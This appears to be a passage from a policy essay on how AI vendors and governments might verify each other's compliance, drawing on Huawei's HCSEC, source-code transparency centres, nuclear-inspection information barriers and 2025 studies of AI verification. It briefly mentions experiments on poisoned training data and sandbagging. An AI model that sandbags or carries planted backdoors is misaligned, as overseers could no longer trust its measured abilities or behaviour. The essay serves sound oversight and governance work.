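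The order also sets rules for Huawei equipment that may stay in other networks. HCSEC, or a replacement approved by ministers, must evaluate the equipment first, and the operator must be satisfied that it is about as secure as rival products. The same applies to software updates. Operators may install an emergency patch without a full evaluation, but they must limit the risk and get the government's agreement to keep using it. A government could apply almost the same rules to a vendor's AI model.

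Ministers now want to act faster and more widely. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), published in August, describes proposed powers over suppliers to data centres, hospitals, energy companies and other critical services. Ministers could order a company to stop using a supplier without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order. Secrecy may prevent panic or retaliation, but a vendor that has not seen a finding cannot correct errors in it or fix the fault.

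### Source-code centres run by vendors

Microsoft and Kaspersky chose a cheaper arrangement, in which government experts visit the vendor. Microsoft has let governments read Windows source code since 2003 and opened its first Transparency Center in 2014, at its headquarters near Seattle. It later opened others, including in Brussels and Beijing. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products.

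| | HCSEC | Microsoft | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the code | Cleared employees of Huawei | Visiting government experts | Visiting government experts and business customers |
| How long they have | Years, full time | The length of a visit | The length of a visit |
| Matching code to product | An aim from the start, achieved for eight builds by 2020 | Mainly a matter of reading the code | Visitors can compile the code and compare the result |
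| Who supervises | A board chaired by the NCSC | Microsoft | Kaspersky |

Visiting experts work for their own government, so the vendor has less influence over them than Huawei had over HCSEC's staff. But they have far less time, and the vendor owns the room and the computers. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and GCHQ had said of telecoms equipment with over a million that "it is just impossible to go through that much code" and be certain of finding everything.

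The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, despite the company's openness and its offer of checks by an independent third party. The main reason was that the Russian government could put pressure on the company. A code review covers the product as it is now, but the US government was worried about what Russia might order later. A foreign government that buys an American AI model can have the same worry about the United States.

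An AI vendor could run a similar centre and let the customer's experts study readable weights without taking a copy. Both sides could keep more of their secrets if the tests ran inside a trusted execution environment, but they would then depend on the hardware.

### Equipment that neither side can rig

Arms inspectors have faced this problem with hardware for decades. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security, they measured the neutrons each missile gave off. AI models have no comparable signal that an outsider could measure.

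Inspecting the warheads themselves is more delicate, because a detailed radiation measurement could reveal how a warhead is built. The inspectors have to worry that a detector supplied by the host country will give a false result, and the host has to worry that one brought by the inspectors will record secrets.

Britain and Norway began working on this in 2007. Their solution was an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement but shows only a red or green light. Engineers from both countries designed it together and kept the electronics simple so each side could understand every part. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays from a closed container, and the electronics compare them with the pattern expected from the declared material. Later versions were meant to recognise weapons-grade plutonium.

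Britain and Norway rehearsed a full inspection in Norway in June 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, and Britain sent the inspectors. A container of radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The prototype confirmed that the cobalt was there, and the inspectors used seals and cameras to keep track of the container as the hosts pretended to dismantle the weapon. The exercise showed that a country without nuclear weapons could take a useful part in such inspections without learning how to build them. It did not solve the problem that inspectors who have never seen a real warhead cannot be sure that the first object the host presents is one.

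A joint design does not stop someone from tampering with a particular device afterwards, so the partners relied on random selection. Suppose the host supplies ten detectors of the same design, and taking one apart always reveals any tampering. The inspectors randomly pick one to use and four others to take apart. The host cheats successfully only if the detector in use is rigged and none of the four is.

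| Detectors the host has rigged | Chance that the inspectors find one | Chance that the trick works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

The host's chance of cheating successfully is never better than one in nine, and at that point its chance of being caught is two in three. The inspectors have to dismantle spare detectors because the host will not let them take away one that has measured a warhead and may have stored secret information. For the same reason, a government would want to keep any checking device that had handled classified prompts.

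An information barrier suits narrow questions about an AI system. A device on a classified network could compare the hash of the running weights with the approved hash and show a green light if they match. Simple electronics could not decide whether a prompt amounts to mass surveillance, and a device that used another AI model to decide would be as hard to inspect as the model it was checking. Random selection is expensive for AI hardware. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and finding a malicious change among a chip's billions of transistors takes a specialised laboratory.

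### Two studies of AI agreements

Two studies from 2025 apply these ideas to agreements between states. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to verify compliance with rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The last column of the table covers whether a vendor could use each layer to check a government customer.

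| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle | Use by a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record what they did, for confidential analysis | Suppliers that a party may distrust; unsolved security problems | Possible, but the customer holds the hardware |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Possible if the tap reveals only a verdict |
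| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for instance, and reveal work that nobody declared | Someone has to build the sensors and trusted computers for the analysis | Good for finding extra use, not its purpose |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Violators may involve only a few loyal people | Needs a channel that may lawfully receive secrets |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff accounts | People may lie undetected | Only if the customer agrees |
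| National intelligence | Agencies spy on each other's activities | Adversarial, and hard for anyone else to confirm | None |

Taps and sensors are attractive because they do not require trust in the chip maker. Both sides could vet the devices and attach them to existing chips. The analysis still needs computers, but these could be small clusters that both sides guard. If a ministry's log accounted for six hours of work in a day but the power meter showed that the server was busy for ten, the ministry would have to explain the other four. But the meter would miss a single forbidden request among 50,000, because that request would use only about 0.002 per cent of the day's energy.

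Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the closest to ready, since these need no new technology. They judge the chip-based and external checks to be further from ready, though they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified in them. They also warn that a verification tool that can switch something off invites abuse, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

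*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may cover even this work. The last two assumptions describe a classified deployment well.

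They rate several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

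The improvement for data centres depends on building special-purpose verification hardware to install in them, and a data centre that all parties have verified, where they could run confidential computations on each other's secrets. The five years are a judgement about what concentrated work could achieve, so they are weak evidence of when the equipment will exist. The low rating for weapons matters to vendors such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose red lines include autonomous weapons. Even in five years, a vendor could probably check what ran in a government's data centre much better than what ran on its drones.

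### What changes when one party is a company

Verification is in some ways easier between a government and the company that sells it a model than between two rival states. The contract can grant inspection rights without a treaty, and inspectors may have to examine only one server room instead of a whole country. Both sides also want the arrangement to continue, because the government needs the product and the company needs the revenue.

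The small scale makes hidden copies harder for inspectors to find. States can search for secret data centres with satellites and spies, but a vendor has no intelligence service. A copied model may also fit on one server in a basement, with far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues had in mind.

Arms control also relies on reciprocity. A country that turns inspectors away can expect its own inspectors to be turned away, whereas a vendor has no equivalent way to retaliate against a government. The vendor can refuse to sell the next version, but its own government may try to compel it, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic. HCSEC is a poor precedent because it checked a vendor on a government's behalf, and no similar public body has inspected a government for a vendor.

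### Choosing an inspector

The vendor and the government have different reasons to distrust each candidate inspector, so they may need different inspectors for a model's weights and a ministry's logs.

| Inspector | Independence | Competence | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute | Strong towards the vendor, weak towards its own government | High on models | Needs the vendor's cooperation; clearances are easy to arrange | Usually advises ministers |
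| Parliamentary committee | Fairly strong towards ministries | Low unless it hires experts | Ministers may withhold secrets | Publicity and political pressure |
| Court-appointed expert | Strong towards both | Depends on the person | A judge can order it, within secrecy law | The judge can issue binding orders |
| Cleared private auditor | Depends on who hires and pays | High on procedures; may need to hire AI specialists | Whatever the contract grants | A report, unless the contract attaches consequences |
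| Allied state | Separate from both, with interests of its own | Varies widely | The customer is likely to resist | Diplomatic |

A national institute is the natural choice for testing a delivered model. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped run experiments on poisoned training data and sandbagging, and it has tested an Anthropic model without seeing the weights. But a vendor would have much less reason to trust a national institute to judge whether another part of the same government had broken the usage policy. In the United States, the equivalent body began inside the Commerce Department, which also issued the order that took Fable 5 offline.

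Parliaments and courts are better placed to challenge a ministry, though usually only after something has gone wrong. In 2013, years after BT had signed its contract with Huawei, the Intelligence and Security Committee criticised officials for not telling ministers about the companies' dealings. The criticism led to the Oversight Board, but the committee could not make the government change who employed HCSEC's staff. Judges can compel more, as the American surveillance court did when it ordered agencies to re-engineer their search tools. But judges depend heavily on the evidence in front of them, and in the Anthropic case no neutral party examined the machines. A judge could fill that gap by appointing an engineer with a security clearance, but the government would still control the clearance.

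Private auditors are easier to arrange in advance. Ernst & Young's cleared staff checked HCSEC's budgets, hiring and reporting for years, and their discovery of the three early reports led to a lasting improvement. But by agreement with the board, they did not examine the technical work or judge whether the whole arrangement was suitable. An AI auditor with similar limits could confirm that a ministry kept its logs as promised without checking whether the uses recorded in them were allowed. An auditing firm that wanted more government work might also hesitate to accuse its customer.

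Inspectors from an allied state would be the least beholden to either side. A European ministry might accept inspectors from a neighbour with which it already shares intelligence, and the vendor might trust them more than the ministry's own staff. But the US Department of War is unlikely to let foreigners read its prompts. The exercise in Norway suggests a partial solution, since inspectors who see only a green or red light do not need to know the secret information behind it.

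Of these inspectors, only a court can force a government to stop. The vendor and the customer would have to decide in the contract what follows from a confirmed breach, such as a deadline to correct it or a right to withhold the next version. They would also have to decide who hears of it first. If they followed HCSEC's usual practice of telling everyone at once, the vendor would have time to respond before the customer could classify the finding.
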